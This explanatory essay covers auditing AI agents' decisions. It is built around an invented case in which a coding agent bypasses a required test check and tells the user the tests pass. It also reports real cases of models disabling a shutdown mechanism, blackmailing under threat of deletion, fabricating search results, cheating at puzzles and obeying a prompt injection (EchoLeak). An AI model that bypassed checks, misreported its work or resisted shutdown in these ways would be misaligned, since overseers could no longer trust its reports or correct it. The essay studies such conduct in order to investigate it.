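# Auditing AI agents' decisions: tracing actions to goals and checking the findings

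## What does an audit of an agent's decision have to establish?

An AI agent is an AI system, today usually a language model with access to tools, that takes a series of actions to carry out a task. Agents write and run software, search the web, send email and make payments, often without a person approving each step. Sometimes an agent does something nobody asked for, such as deleting a file, working around a safeguard, or reporting a result it never obtained. An audit is the investigation that follows, in which the auditor tries to work out what the agent did, what led to it and, where the evidence allows, what the agent was trying to achieve.

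The main source of evidence is the transcript, the record of one agent run. It contains the instructions and other inputs the model received, the tool calls it made, the results of those calls, and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text the model wrote before it acted or answered. The chain of thought is valuable to an auditor because it often includes plans and assumptions that don't appear in the final answer, but it does not always match the process that produced the action.

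In an invented example, the invoice run, a software team asks a coding agent to fix a rounding error in its invoicing program. The instructions require the program's full set of automated tests, the test suite, to pass before the agent commits the change to the team's shared code. The agent finds the fault and edits two lines. It starts the suite, which times out after ten minutes. In its chain of thought, the agent writes that the suite is slow, the change is tiny and the invoice tests are the ones that matter. It runs those twelve tests, and they pass. It then commits the change with an option that switches off the required check, and tells the user that the error is fixed and the tests pass.

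### Events, causes and motives

An auditor of the invoice run might write that the agent committed the change with the required check switched off, that it did so because the test tool timed out, or that it wanted to look as though it had finished the job. These claims describe the same few minutes but need quite different evidence.

The claim that the check was switched off is about events, so the auditor can settle it by reading the commands in the transcript and comparing them with the state of the shared code.

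Saying that the timeout caused the shortcut implies that the agent would have behaved differently if the suite had finished. The transcript shows only the order of events, so an investigator needs a counterfactual test, which means rerunning the agent with one feature of its situation changed, in this case a longer time limit, and checking whether its behaviour changes. A single rerun is weak evidence because a language model can act differently on the same input. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI systems after incidents, cites earlier work that treats this nondeterminism as a fundamental limit on reconstructing what an agent did. The investigator therefore runs the agent many times under each limit and compares how often it takes the shortcut. If it skipped the check in 30 of 100 runs with the short limit and in 2 of 100 with the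 long one, the timeout would clearly matter.

It would probably not be the only cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows from accident investigation in fields such as aviation and treats an incident as the end of a chain of causes. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent, including its scaffolding, the software that passes text between the model and its tools. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the available information. Cognitive errors are observable failures to notice, understand, decide or execute, and the term does not imply that the agent thinks as a person does. In the invoice run, training that rewarded finished tasks would be a system factor, the ten-minute limit would be a contextual factor, and mistaking the timeout for a harmless glitch would be a cognitive error. All three could be present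 at once. The auditor needs the developer's documentation to examine the training, details of the test tool to examine the limit, and the chain of thought to examine the misreading.

The claim that the agent wanted to look finished is a claim about its motive, the goal, desire or value that an auditor cites to explain the action. The evidence for this claim is weak. The agent may have been trying to appear successful, but it may instead have been avoiding a long wait, or guessing that the team would rather have a two-line fix today than a full test run tomorrow. The whole transcript fits all three motives, and so does the result of the counterfactual test, since a longer time limit would remove the reason for the shortcut in each case. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating why models misbehave, calls this a many-to-one inference problem, in which behaviour underdetermines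 motivation.

According to the essay, experience with people may also be a poor guide to a model's motives, because a model can act on considerations that would not occur to a human observer. In one case Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, fabricated web search results after testers had planted defamatory material about the company in them. This looked like deception on Anthropic's behalf, but the model had interpreted the material as a prompt injection, a hostile instruction hidden in its input, which it had been trained to ignore. A model may also lack a single coherent motive, since one part of its internal machinery could drive an action while another represents a negative judgement of it. The essay therefore defines motivations modestly, as simple factors that help explain a model's behaviour across many contexts, which leaves open the philosophical question of whether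 the model is acting for a goal.

An investigator also cannot look up why an agent acted. *Model Incrimination*, a research paper that examines concerning behaviour in six test environments, acknowledges that its investigators had no access to the truth about a model's reasons. Their standard of evidence was agreement between independent experiments. That standard is reasonable, but weaker than the one for events, where an investigator can check whether a command appears in the log.

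### Mistakes and misaligned actions

The remedy for a harmful action often depends on what the agent took itself to be doing, so an auditor has reason to look beyond causes even though this is difficult. A harmful action is a mistake if the agent did not register that it goes against what the user or developer wants, and misaligned if the agent registered this and acted anyway.

Suppose a company finds that its model has deleted the code that monitors it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* explains how the right response depends on why the model did it. If the model was confused and was, for instance, trying to make the system run faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the model meant to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around the filter, and the company needs sturdier and more expensive protection. The agent's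 reason also matters in the invoice run, on a smaller scale. If the agent believed the twelve invoice tests satisfied the instruction, it needs a clearer instruction and a longer time limit. If it knew that the team would object, blocking the option it used may only lead it to another shortcut, such as editing the slow tests so that they finish early.

A bad action is weak evidence of a bad motive, so auditors have good reason not to assume the worst. The essay lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more benign explanation. In one, models working on mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the behaviour disappeared once the investigators made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over finishing the problems. The ten cases are examples given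 to support an argument, so they don't show how often alarming behaviour is innocent.

A real case similar to the invoice run shows that strong evidence of an agent's motive can still leave open whether it knew its action was unwanted. Investigators asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to add an automatic type check to a software library and then commit a small file. The library already contained so many type errors that the new check blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, the model got around the check without fixing all the errors, contrary to its instructions. The investigators concluded that the model did tend to avoid effort. They found no substantial evidence that it knew the developer would disapprove, but warned that their tests could have missed such knowledge. An audit therefore has to establish separately what the agent was after and whether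 it recognized the conflict with its instructions.

Outsiders often lack the information they need to audit an agent's decision. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that could make it reveal confidential data when a malicious email contained hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues found that the public advisories described what happened but left out the information that would show why Copilot complied. It may have failed to tell the hidden commands from a user's request, or it may have recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. An investigator would need the activity logs and the model's reasoning traces to determine which happened, and neither is public.

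### What has to be on record

An audit can only use evidence that somebody kept. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an audit, and breaks auditability into five conditions.

| Condition | The auditor's question | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log has an entry for a database call but lacks the query and the data that came back |
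| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log includes the email an agent sent but omits an earlier version that a policy check blocked |
| Policy checkability | Can the record settle whether the agent complied? | A rule requires prior approval, and the log has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The log identifies the agent that made a call but not the agent that delegated the task |
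| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Someone can alter entries without detection |

The conditions come from Nian and colleagues, who write an audit's verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action under audit, c is the context in which it occurred, ν is the judgement "comply" or "violate" under a stated policy, r is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ is the guarantee that protects the record from tampering. For the invoice run, s would be the commit with the check switched off, and c would be the timeout and the partial test run that preceded it. The judgement ν would be "violate", r would be the agent and the team that instructed it, and σ might be a digital signature on the log. None of the five terms covers what the agent was trying to achieve.

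Nian and colleagues allow a third outcome besides "comply" and "violate": undecidable from the record. They prove that if a policy depends on a field that every relevant entry lacks, no amount of other logging makes the policy decidable. For example, if the team's log kept the names of commands but dropped their options, nobody could tell from it whether the agent had switched off the check. The framework covers only structural policies, meaning rules that a machine can check, such as "The full suite must pass before a commit". It does not cover a rule like "Do not mislead the user about testing". The agent's report that the tests pass was true of twelve tests, but it could still have misled the user.

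Keeping good records need not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues cite their own tool, which intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against policy and writes a signed record. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while the model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. However, they have not yet demonstrated a complete audit of a single deployed system under all five conditions.

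Regulators and developers are moving towards a similar principle, that authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions during and after a run. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. Recent guidance for agent developers goes further and calls for logs of how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. These logs are more direct evidence of the agent's motive than a list of commands.

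To test a causal claim with counterfactuals, an investigator must also be able to recreate the situation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists the full message history and snapshots of the file system as the minimum. Ezell and colleagues add the exact model version and settings such as the random seed. Even these records may not be enough if the agent used live outside services that have since changed. Investigators may also have limited time to collect them. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and under agreements with some approved customers it kept none.

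From a complete log, an auditor of the invoice run could establish every command the agent ran and every word of its chain of thought, but not why it acted. The agent might have wanted to avoid a wait, to appear successful or to spare the team a delay. To tell these motives apart, the auditor could use the log as a starting point for experiments.

### The four steps of an audit

An audit runs through four steps: record the run, flag it as worth attention, explain it, and check the finding.

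*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends a deliberately low threshold for reporting misbehaviour that developers observe in their own models, so that reports include early warning signs as well as confirmed cases. But people investigating a model's motives want few false alarms, because each case takes a lot of work. Developers can meet both needs by reporting widely and escalating only the most suspicious incidents to a full investigation.

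To explain a flagged run, an investigator reads the transcript for possible causes and motives, then tests them by changing the agent's situation. Each resulting finding is one claim in the audit report, such as "the agent switched off the required check".

Findings need checking because auditors make mistakes, and AI systems now do much of the auditing. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. It had over a thousand very long transcripts to examine, and its data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. METR reported that it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

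Ground truth is the correct answer against which a checker scores an audit's finding. The checker knows it either because it was built into the test or because experts have agreed on it. Precision is the share of reported findings that are correct, and recall is the share of real problems that the audit reported. If an audit of the invoice run reported only the switched-off check, its precision would be perfect, but its recall would be lower because it missed the misleading message to the user. A checker can score the finding about the switched-off check against the command log. The log doesn't record whether the agent wanted to look successful, so to score that finding researchers have to rely on expert judgement or on test models in which they planted a goal.

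## What does it mean to say that an agent acted for a goal?

When an auditor reports that the invoice agent skipped the full test suite because it wanted to look successful, the finding could mean that this desire caused the agent to skip the tests, or only that treating the agent as if it had the desire is a good way to predict what it does. Philosophers developed both readings to explain human behavior. Researchers have since adapted them to AI systems, and some doubt that either gives an auditor anything objective to find.

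### Reasons as causes

The best-known causal account comes from Donald Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), which opens with his 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". For Davidson, a reason for acting combines a favourable attitude, such as a desire, towards actions of a certain kind with a belief that this action is of that kind. Suppose someone flips a switch because she wants to light the room and believes that the switch will do it. She also unknowingly alerts a prowler that she is home. Flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are the same action, but her reason explains it only under the first description. An auditor likewise has to say which description of an action a motive explains. The invoice agent's commit both finished the task and put undertested code into the shared copy, but a desire to finish explains the commit only as finishing the task.

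A person can have a reason to do something and do it, but for a different reason. Davidson imagines someone who poisons Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way. Both desires fit the act, and the poisoner may be wrong about which one led to the poisoning. Davidson argued that the real reason is the one that caused the action, and that no rival account explains the "because" in "he did it because he wanted to". Many philosophers at the time held that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, credits Davidson's essay with making the causal view dominant.

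One objection was that causes imply laws, and no law predicts what people do from what they want. Davidson replied that someone who sees a rock break a window knows what broke it, even if she can't predict which blows will break which windows. By the same reasoning, an auditor could establish why an agent took a particular shortcut without a general theory of when models take shortcuts.

The causal account has a gap, however. Suppose Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The plan makes him so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. His plan caused the death, but he did not run the man over in order to carry it out. The desire has to cause the action in the right way. Davidson had hoped to spell out sufficient conditions for intentional action, but he later gave up that hope.

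### Motives as patterns that predict behaviour

Daniel Dennett, another American philosopher, based his account on prediction. An observer can predict a system's behaviour from its physical state (the physical stance) or from what its makers designed it to do (the design stance). When a system is too complex for either, the observer can treat it as having beliefs and desires and work out what it would be rational for it to do (the intentional stance). Dennett held that attributing beliefs and desires to a system is justified when doing so predicts its behaviour reliably in many situations, and that such a system really is a believer.

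Dennett argued in his essay "True Believers" that the patterns are real, so this is not the view that motives are useful fictions. He contrasts an observer from Earth, who predicts people's behaviour from their beliefs and desires, with a Martian who lacks that strategy. People reach the result the observer predicted despite countless small physical disturbances. To the Martian this would look like a miracle, because the Martian has missed a pattern that exists whether or not anyone notices it.

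The view is weak when two attributions predict equally well. Wanting to look successful and wanting to avoid a wait both predict the invoice agent's shortcut. Davidson would say that there is a fact about which desire caused it, even if nobody can find out. On Dennett's account, the two attributions are equally valid until someone finds a situation in which they predict different things. The accounts may differ less in practice. *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter*, a discussion on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, points out that an attribution which has to predict behaviour in new situations will do best if it mirrors the behaviour's actual causes.

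### A formal definition of intention

Neither philosopher gave a procedure that an investigator could run on an AI system. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) proposed one in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, which builds up a definition of intention in three steps.

They began with the idea that an agent intends an outcome of its action if a different action would be just as good for the agent with that outcome guaranteed. In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 100 to Bob and he cares about nothing else, so burning the garage is worth 100. Bob intends an outcome of the fire if guaranteeing that outcome would make leaving the garage alone worth 100 too.

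| Guaranteed even if Bob leaves the garage alone | Value to Bob of leaving it alone | As good as burning it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| The payout | 100 | Yes |
| The destruction of Alice's car | 0 | No |
| Both | 100 | Yes |

Bob therefore intended the payout. He foresaw the destruction of the car but did not intend it. The last row shows why the definition must also require that the set of guaranteed outcomes contain nothing unnecessary. Guaranteeing the payout alone is enough to make leaving the garage as good as what he did, so the set excludes the destruction of the car.

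The next step allows for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, and none of these alone would make her give. She intends all three outcomes because keeping the money would be as attractive as giving it away if all three were guaranteed even when she kept it, but not if only one were. She does not intend to receive the charity's newsletter, which comes with the donation.

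The last step relates intentions to circumstances. For example, a spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine enters the minefield by chance, the spy did not intentionally cause this, because it would have happened anyway.

In the full definition, π is the policy the agent follows, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and π′ is an alternative policy. An agent intends a set of outcomes O if O belongs to some set Y, and there are circumstances W, including the actual ones, such that for some π′

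E_π[U] ≤ E_π′[U, with Y fixed in W at the values it has under π]

and no smaller Y or W will do. Here U is the value of the result to the agent and E is the average that the agent expects, given its own beliefs about what causes what. Because the calculation uses the agent's beliefs, it gives the right answer about Louis, who did not know that the pedestrian was his uncle. But the inequality only compares how good two policies are for the agent. It takes for granted that the agent chose its policy because of that comparison, which is the link that Davidson thought an explanation had to establish.

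An investigator can rarely inspect an agent's beliefs or values directly, so Ward and colleagues added a behavioural version of their definition. The investigator fixes an outcome in advance and checks whether the agent behaves differently. Ward and colleagues proved that the two versions agree if the agent behaves optimally under every such intervention and switches policy only when it strictly gains from switching. Real models meet these conditions only roughly, at best.

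Their demonstrations with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, show that the definition can give both plausible and misleading results. When a user feared a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to seek emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get the user medical attention. In another exchange, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, or that the name may have changed how it weighed helpfulness against harmlessness. In either case, the added sentence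 changed something besides whether the user already knew how to make C-4, and any counterfactual test can go wrong in this way.

The definition captures what lawyers call direct intent. A broader legal notion, indirect intent, also covers side effects that were almost certain. The undertested code in the invoice run is like Alice's car, in that the agent may have foreseen it without intending it. The commit was still a misaligned action if the agent registered that the team would object, so finding that the agent intended no harm is not enough to clear the agent.

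### Logging what a system believes and wants

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) asks whether an investigator could read an agent's beliefs and desires from its internal workings. He argues that explaining an AI system means finding its propositional attitudes, which are attitudes such as belief or desire towards a proposition such as "it is hot outside". Knowing which concepts are active is not enough, because a model in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either, since a model that represents a group of people being refused loans may believe that this happens or have it as a goal.

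Chalmers's proposal is thought logging, a system that takes the computational facts about a model and produces a running list of its attitudes. His sample log for a chess program records the goal of winning, a judgement with 0.8 confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A log for the invoice run might look like this:

| Type of entry | Content |
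|---|---|
| Goal | The user sees the task as finished |
| Judgement (confidence 0.9) | The full suite will time out again |
| Judgement (confidence 0.7) | The team would object to a commit without the full suite |
| Goal | Commit with the check switched off |
| Action | Commit with the check switched off |

With a log like this, an auditor could see both the agent's motive and its awareness that the team would object. Chalmers would also like the log to record reasons by linking each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it. A complete log is impossible, since a system that believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it. The log could cover only the attitudes that are active at the time. In a neural network, the activations would encode these, while the weights would hold the dormant ones.

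Building such a log requires a theory of what makes an internal state a belief or a goal. Chalmers draws on two principles, information (what in the world the state correlates with) and use (what the state makes the system do). Roughly, a system has a goal when it acts in ways that would achieve that goal if its beliefs were true. Researchers have made some progress on both principles for beliefs. In a model trained to play the board game Othello, they used probes to read from the activations whether a square held a black tile. When they altered those activations, the model chose moves that suited the board the new activations represented.

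Goals are harder to probe for than beliefs, because training a probe requires examples with known correct answers. The Othello board supplies these for beliefs, but no comparable record exists for goals. An internal feature that tracks a behaviour also does not amount to a goal. Anthropic researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model is being sycophantic, but Chalmers notes that a model can be sycophantic without having the goal of being sycophantic, or even the concept. He expects thought logging to take decades and warns that a sophisticated system might find ways to evade it.

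None of this requires a model to have a mind. Chalmers is willing to use a minimal notion of representations and goals, under which even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a target temperature as its goal.

### The sceptical case

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can objectively measure whether a system is pursuing a goal. Their running example is whether a mouse in a maze wants cheese.

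Rajcic and Søgaard direct some of their cases at the definition that an agent pursues a goal to the extent that it behaves as if it were optimising for that goal. If a maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random behaves optimally. The same is true of a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it turns. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that technical repairs can deal with these problems. Ward and colleagues' definition avoids them because, under that definition, an agent can't intend an outcome it believes it can't influence.

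It is harder to decide how specifically to describe the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and for any goal one can add another detail and ask whether the agent wanted that too. A good answer in Davidson's essay is that desires are general by nature. Someone who wants to turn on the light has no exact moment or movement in mind, so many different actions would satisfy her. An auditor can also stop adding detail when more would not change the remedy. For example, the auditor needs to determine whether the invoice agent wanted to look successful to this user or to users in general only if the two goals would call for different fixes.

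Rajcic and Søgaard then put a second mouse in the maze. If it walks away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and the first mouse's best move depends on which. As the number of possible decisions grows, working out optimal behaviour soon becomes impractical. This seriously limits audits of groups of agents, and Ward and colleagues' definition covers only a single decision by one agent. But this is a limit on measurement, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something does not show that it is absent. An auditor could replay the other agents' recorded messages and vary only one agent's situation, though this would not show how the others would have reacted.

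Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that anyone can find goals by looking inside a model, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, but the experiment only weakly supports such a broad claim. They concede that they may have used the wrong kind of probe. The experiment also compared the weights of separately trained networks, whereas an auditor reading one model's activations during a run doesn't need a signature that all systems share.

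A goal can also depend on facts outside the agent. An astronaut heading for the Evening Star is on her way to Venus, whether or not she knows it. Chalmers suggests either including the relevant facts about the environment or describing the goal as the agent represents it, for example as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". Auditors often need the second approach, because whether an agent registered a conflict with its instructions depends on how it represented its own action.

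Rajcic and Søgaard add an argument from biology. In one study of mice, researchers found brain activity that tracked the animals' progress through a task, which suggests that an animal can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. This counts against searching for a single "goal" component in a model, but not against Chalmers's broader notion, since he allows that a system can have beliefs and desires without having separate parts for them in its internal design.

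Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measuring goals shows only how well a modelling framework fits a system, because several attributions can each predict well in their own contexts. That is a fair warning about attributions tested in a single setting. It is less convincing when an attribution keeps making correct predictions in new settings, since the observer's choice of framework cannot by itself explain the success. They are open to goal attribution as a practical tool, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use it only where those assumptions suit the setting. They would rather watch how agents behave in realistic simulations, but acknowledge that these simulations could go out of date as people find new uses for agents.

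### Does a model have one set of motives?

All these accounts refer to what "the agent" wanted, which may suggest more unity than a language model has. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes conflicts between a model's internal parts, and also raises the possibility that a model holds a belief at one point in a text and lacks it at another. Chalmers suggests that a model whose answers change with the wording of the question may have no settled belief, only beliefs relative to a context, and he points out that people can be in a similar state.

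It is also unclear whose motives an auditor is investigating. Developers train a language model to continue text of every kind, then train it further to write as a particular character, the assistant that users talk to. The underlying model may influence the assistant's words in ways that aren't part of that character. So if Claude blackmails someone in a test, it is unclear whether this reveals anything about the assistant's ethics in general. In work the essay cites, Hopman and colleagues threatened Claude Opus 4.1 with deletion. The blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18% when they removed an instruction telling the model to consider what the situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Much of the apparent drive for self-preservation seems to have depended on that instruction.

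A prompt can also supply a goal directly. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped when the user mentioned a banana, and kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple instead. It was clearly pursuing a goal, but that goal came from the conversation and may not have lasted beyond it.

The essay defines a motive as a simple factor that helps explain behaviour across many contexts, which avoids much of this difficulty. An auditor can use this definition without assuming that the model's motives form a consistent whole or deciding between the character and the underlying model. The auditor can also test for such a factor, for example by checking whether an agent exaggerates its success more often when tasks are hard or oversight is weak. The results may show that the motive is narrower than it first seemed. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google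 model, often cheated at puzzles, and prompting did little to stop it. Most of the cheating disappeared when it played against a human, so "it cheats when there is no human opponent" describes its behaviour better than "it is willing to cheat".

The modest definition cannot account for a motive that operates only once. Davidson accepted that a man may boast from vanity just once in his life. Under the modest definition, a factor that affected only one run would not count as a motive, so the auditor could explain what triggered the action but not what goal the agent was pursuing.

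### What an auditor would have to show

Each account sets a different standard for the finding that the invoice agent skipped the suite in order to look successful.

| Account | What the auditor would have to show |
|---|---|
| Davidson | The agent wanted to look successful, believed the shortcut would achieve this, and took the shortcut because of that desire and belief |
| Dennett | Attributing this desire predicts the agent's behaviour reliably, and better than rival attributions such as avoiding a wait |
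| Ward and colleagues | If the agent were certain to look successful anyway, waiting for the suite would be at least as good for it as the shortcut, or, in the behavioural version, it would stop taking the shortcut |
| Chalmers | The agent's internal states included this goal, as distinct from merely containing the concept of success |
| Rajcic and Søgaard | The attribution is useful under stated assumptions about the agent and its setting, with no claim to an objective measurement |
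| *If we had a misalignment warning shot* | The same simple factor helps explain what the agent does on other tasks |

Evidence that meets one standard can fail another. If the agent exaggerates its success on many tasks, that supports the finding in Dennett's sense, but the agent may still have taken this particular shortcut to avoid a wait. An auditor might also show that a desire to look successful caused this one shortcut and still be unable to predict what the agent will do next. The report should therefore say whether it explains a single action or describes a tendency, because a developer choosing a safeguard mostly needs to know about the tendency.

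## How far can goals be worked out from behaviour alone?

To describe an agent's tendencies, an auditor has to observe its behaviour across many runs and infer what goals it might have. Inverse reinforcement learning is a formal version of this task from machine learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an observed policy and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Researchers mostly use it to learn what people want so that a machine can help them get it, but the reasoning applies just as well to an agent under audit.

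### One choice, many rewards

After the timeout, the invoice agent took its shortcut. It could instead have rerun the full suite with a longer limit, or stopped and reported the problem. The table gives four invented reward functions for that decision.

| What the reward function counts | Take the shortcut | Rerun the suite | Report the timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking finished today | 1 | 0 | 0 |
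| Minutes spent, as a cost | −2 | −40 | −3 |
| Value to the team of a fix today | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shortcut has the highest score in the first three rows and ties in the last, so all four reward functions fit what the agent did. Doubling every number in a row, or adding ten to each, gives another function that fits. That kind of ambiguity is harmless because the agent's ranking of the options stays the same.

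New situations can rule out some of the rival explanations. If the software sent the timeout report automatically, reporting would take no time. An agent whose only goal is to save time would then stop and let the report go out, while one whose goal is to look finished would still take the shortcut. The all-zero reward function fits the behaviour in every such test, because it makes all choices equally good. Early methods avoided it by choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms its alternatives by the widest margin.

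This elimination works only if the agent picks the option it values most. An agent that wants to save time but always commits out of habit would take the shortcut in both situations. Many later methods allow for random mistakes by assuming that the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value, which makes better options more likely but never certain. These methods still go wrong when the errors are systematic. If an agent misreads every timeout as a harmless glitch, they will treat the repeated error as a preference.

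### Why behaviour cannot settle the matter

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer about an agent's preferences without knowing how the agent errs. They divide the agent into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's competence, biases and mistakes. Any pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π is a possible explanation of the observed policy π.

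Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. They prove it in one line by choosing the planner that produces the policy whatever the reward. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. For any policy, they also give three extreme pairs of planner and reward function that fit it.

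| Planner | Reward function | What it would imply about the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and follows π | 0 for everything | It wanted nothing and acted by rote |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | It wanted each action for its own sake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | It always did what it wanted least |

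Rerunning the agent more times would not help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. The three pairs make exactly the same predictions as a sensible account of the agent.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle which goals an agent has. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a planner and reward function. A program that generates the sensible account can also compute the policy, and a few more lines turn that policy into any of the extreme pairs. Each extreme pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation available. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also takes very little code, so simplicity cannot distinguish an agent's goals from their exact opposite. Both results assume a programming language in which these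 operations are short. Ordinary languages meet this condition, but it has no agreed formal definition.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible account of a person is longer than the extreme ones, so a preference for simplicity would pick the wrong answer. The sensible account has to specify every bias in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. The proven results are already a problem for auditors, because a rule that doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite is no use by itself.

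The problem is most serious when an auditor has to decide whether a harmful action was a mistake. The agent may have wanted to follow the instructions but misjudged the timeout, which would mean it had a good reward function and a faulty planner. Or it may have wanted to be done and known how to manage it, in which case the reward function was bad and the planner competent. Either explanation accounts for the same commit, and a sufficiently detailed account of the agent's misjudgements could make the first one fit every rerun too.

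People do infer one another's goals, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. Dennett's intentional stance assumes that the system acts rationally. An auditor may also assume that a model understands the rule about the full suite because it can quote it. Such assumptions may be reasonable, but the audit report should state them because the finding depends on them. The theorem also covers only behaviour, and an auditor may have other evidence of how a model errs, such as its training records or internal activations.

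### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Once an investigator accepts an assumption about how agents err, it becomes possible to measure how strongly behaviour supports a particular goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, follow Dennett in asking how useful a goal is for predicting what a system does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

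MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π[ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

Here U is the suspected goal, written as a utility function, and π is the agent's actual policy. The sum runs over the agent's decisions D. Pa_D is the information the agent has when it makes a decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of options open to it. The policies π* are models of an agent that pursues U. For each achievable level of success, the set contains the most random policy that reaches it, so the set covers incompetent as well as competent agents and assumes as little else as possible. The first logarithm measures how well the best of these models predicts the agent's choices, and the second measures how well random guessing does.

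In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model policy does the same. Its average score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, using natural logarithms, while guessing scores log 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG for getting cheese. A mouse that always went to the cheese would get the maximum of 0.69, and one that moved at random would get 0.

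Any such measure has to rule out a trivial answer, because every fixed policy perfectly maximises a utility function that rewards whatever the policy does. This is the second of Armstrong and Mindermann's extreme pairs. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by having the investigator define the goal over variables that exclude the agent's own actions, such as whether the mouse ends up with the cheese. A mouse that always turns left is completely predictable, and a utility function over its movements would give it the full 0.69. But it reaches the cheese only half the time, and no utility function over the cheese predicts its turns better than guessing, so its MEG for cheese is 0. An agent also scores 0 for any outcome it can't influence. For the invoice agent, "the commit command runs" would be a poor variable, and "the user believes the task is finished" a better one.

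The measure does not distinguish a goal from its opposite. A mouse that always flees the cheese also scores 0.69, because the utility function predicts its behaviour equally well in reverse. MacDermott and colleagues suggest separating the two cases by convention, adding a minus sign to the score whenever an agent does worse than chance.

An auditor who uses an algorithm to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour may find a narrower goal than the one the developer trained the agent to pursue. In small experiments, researchers computed the best policies for reaching a goal region in a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along one edge, then enlarged the region from one square to four. They scored how strongly the agent's behaviour indicated that it was pursuing the true goal. This score fell as the region grew, because the task became easier and success was weaker evidence of trying. When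 the algorithm had to find the goal, the score stayed high, because the agent headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal described its path better.

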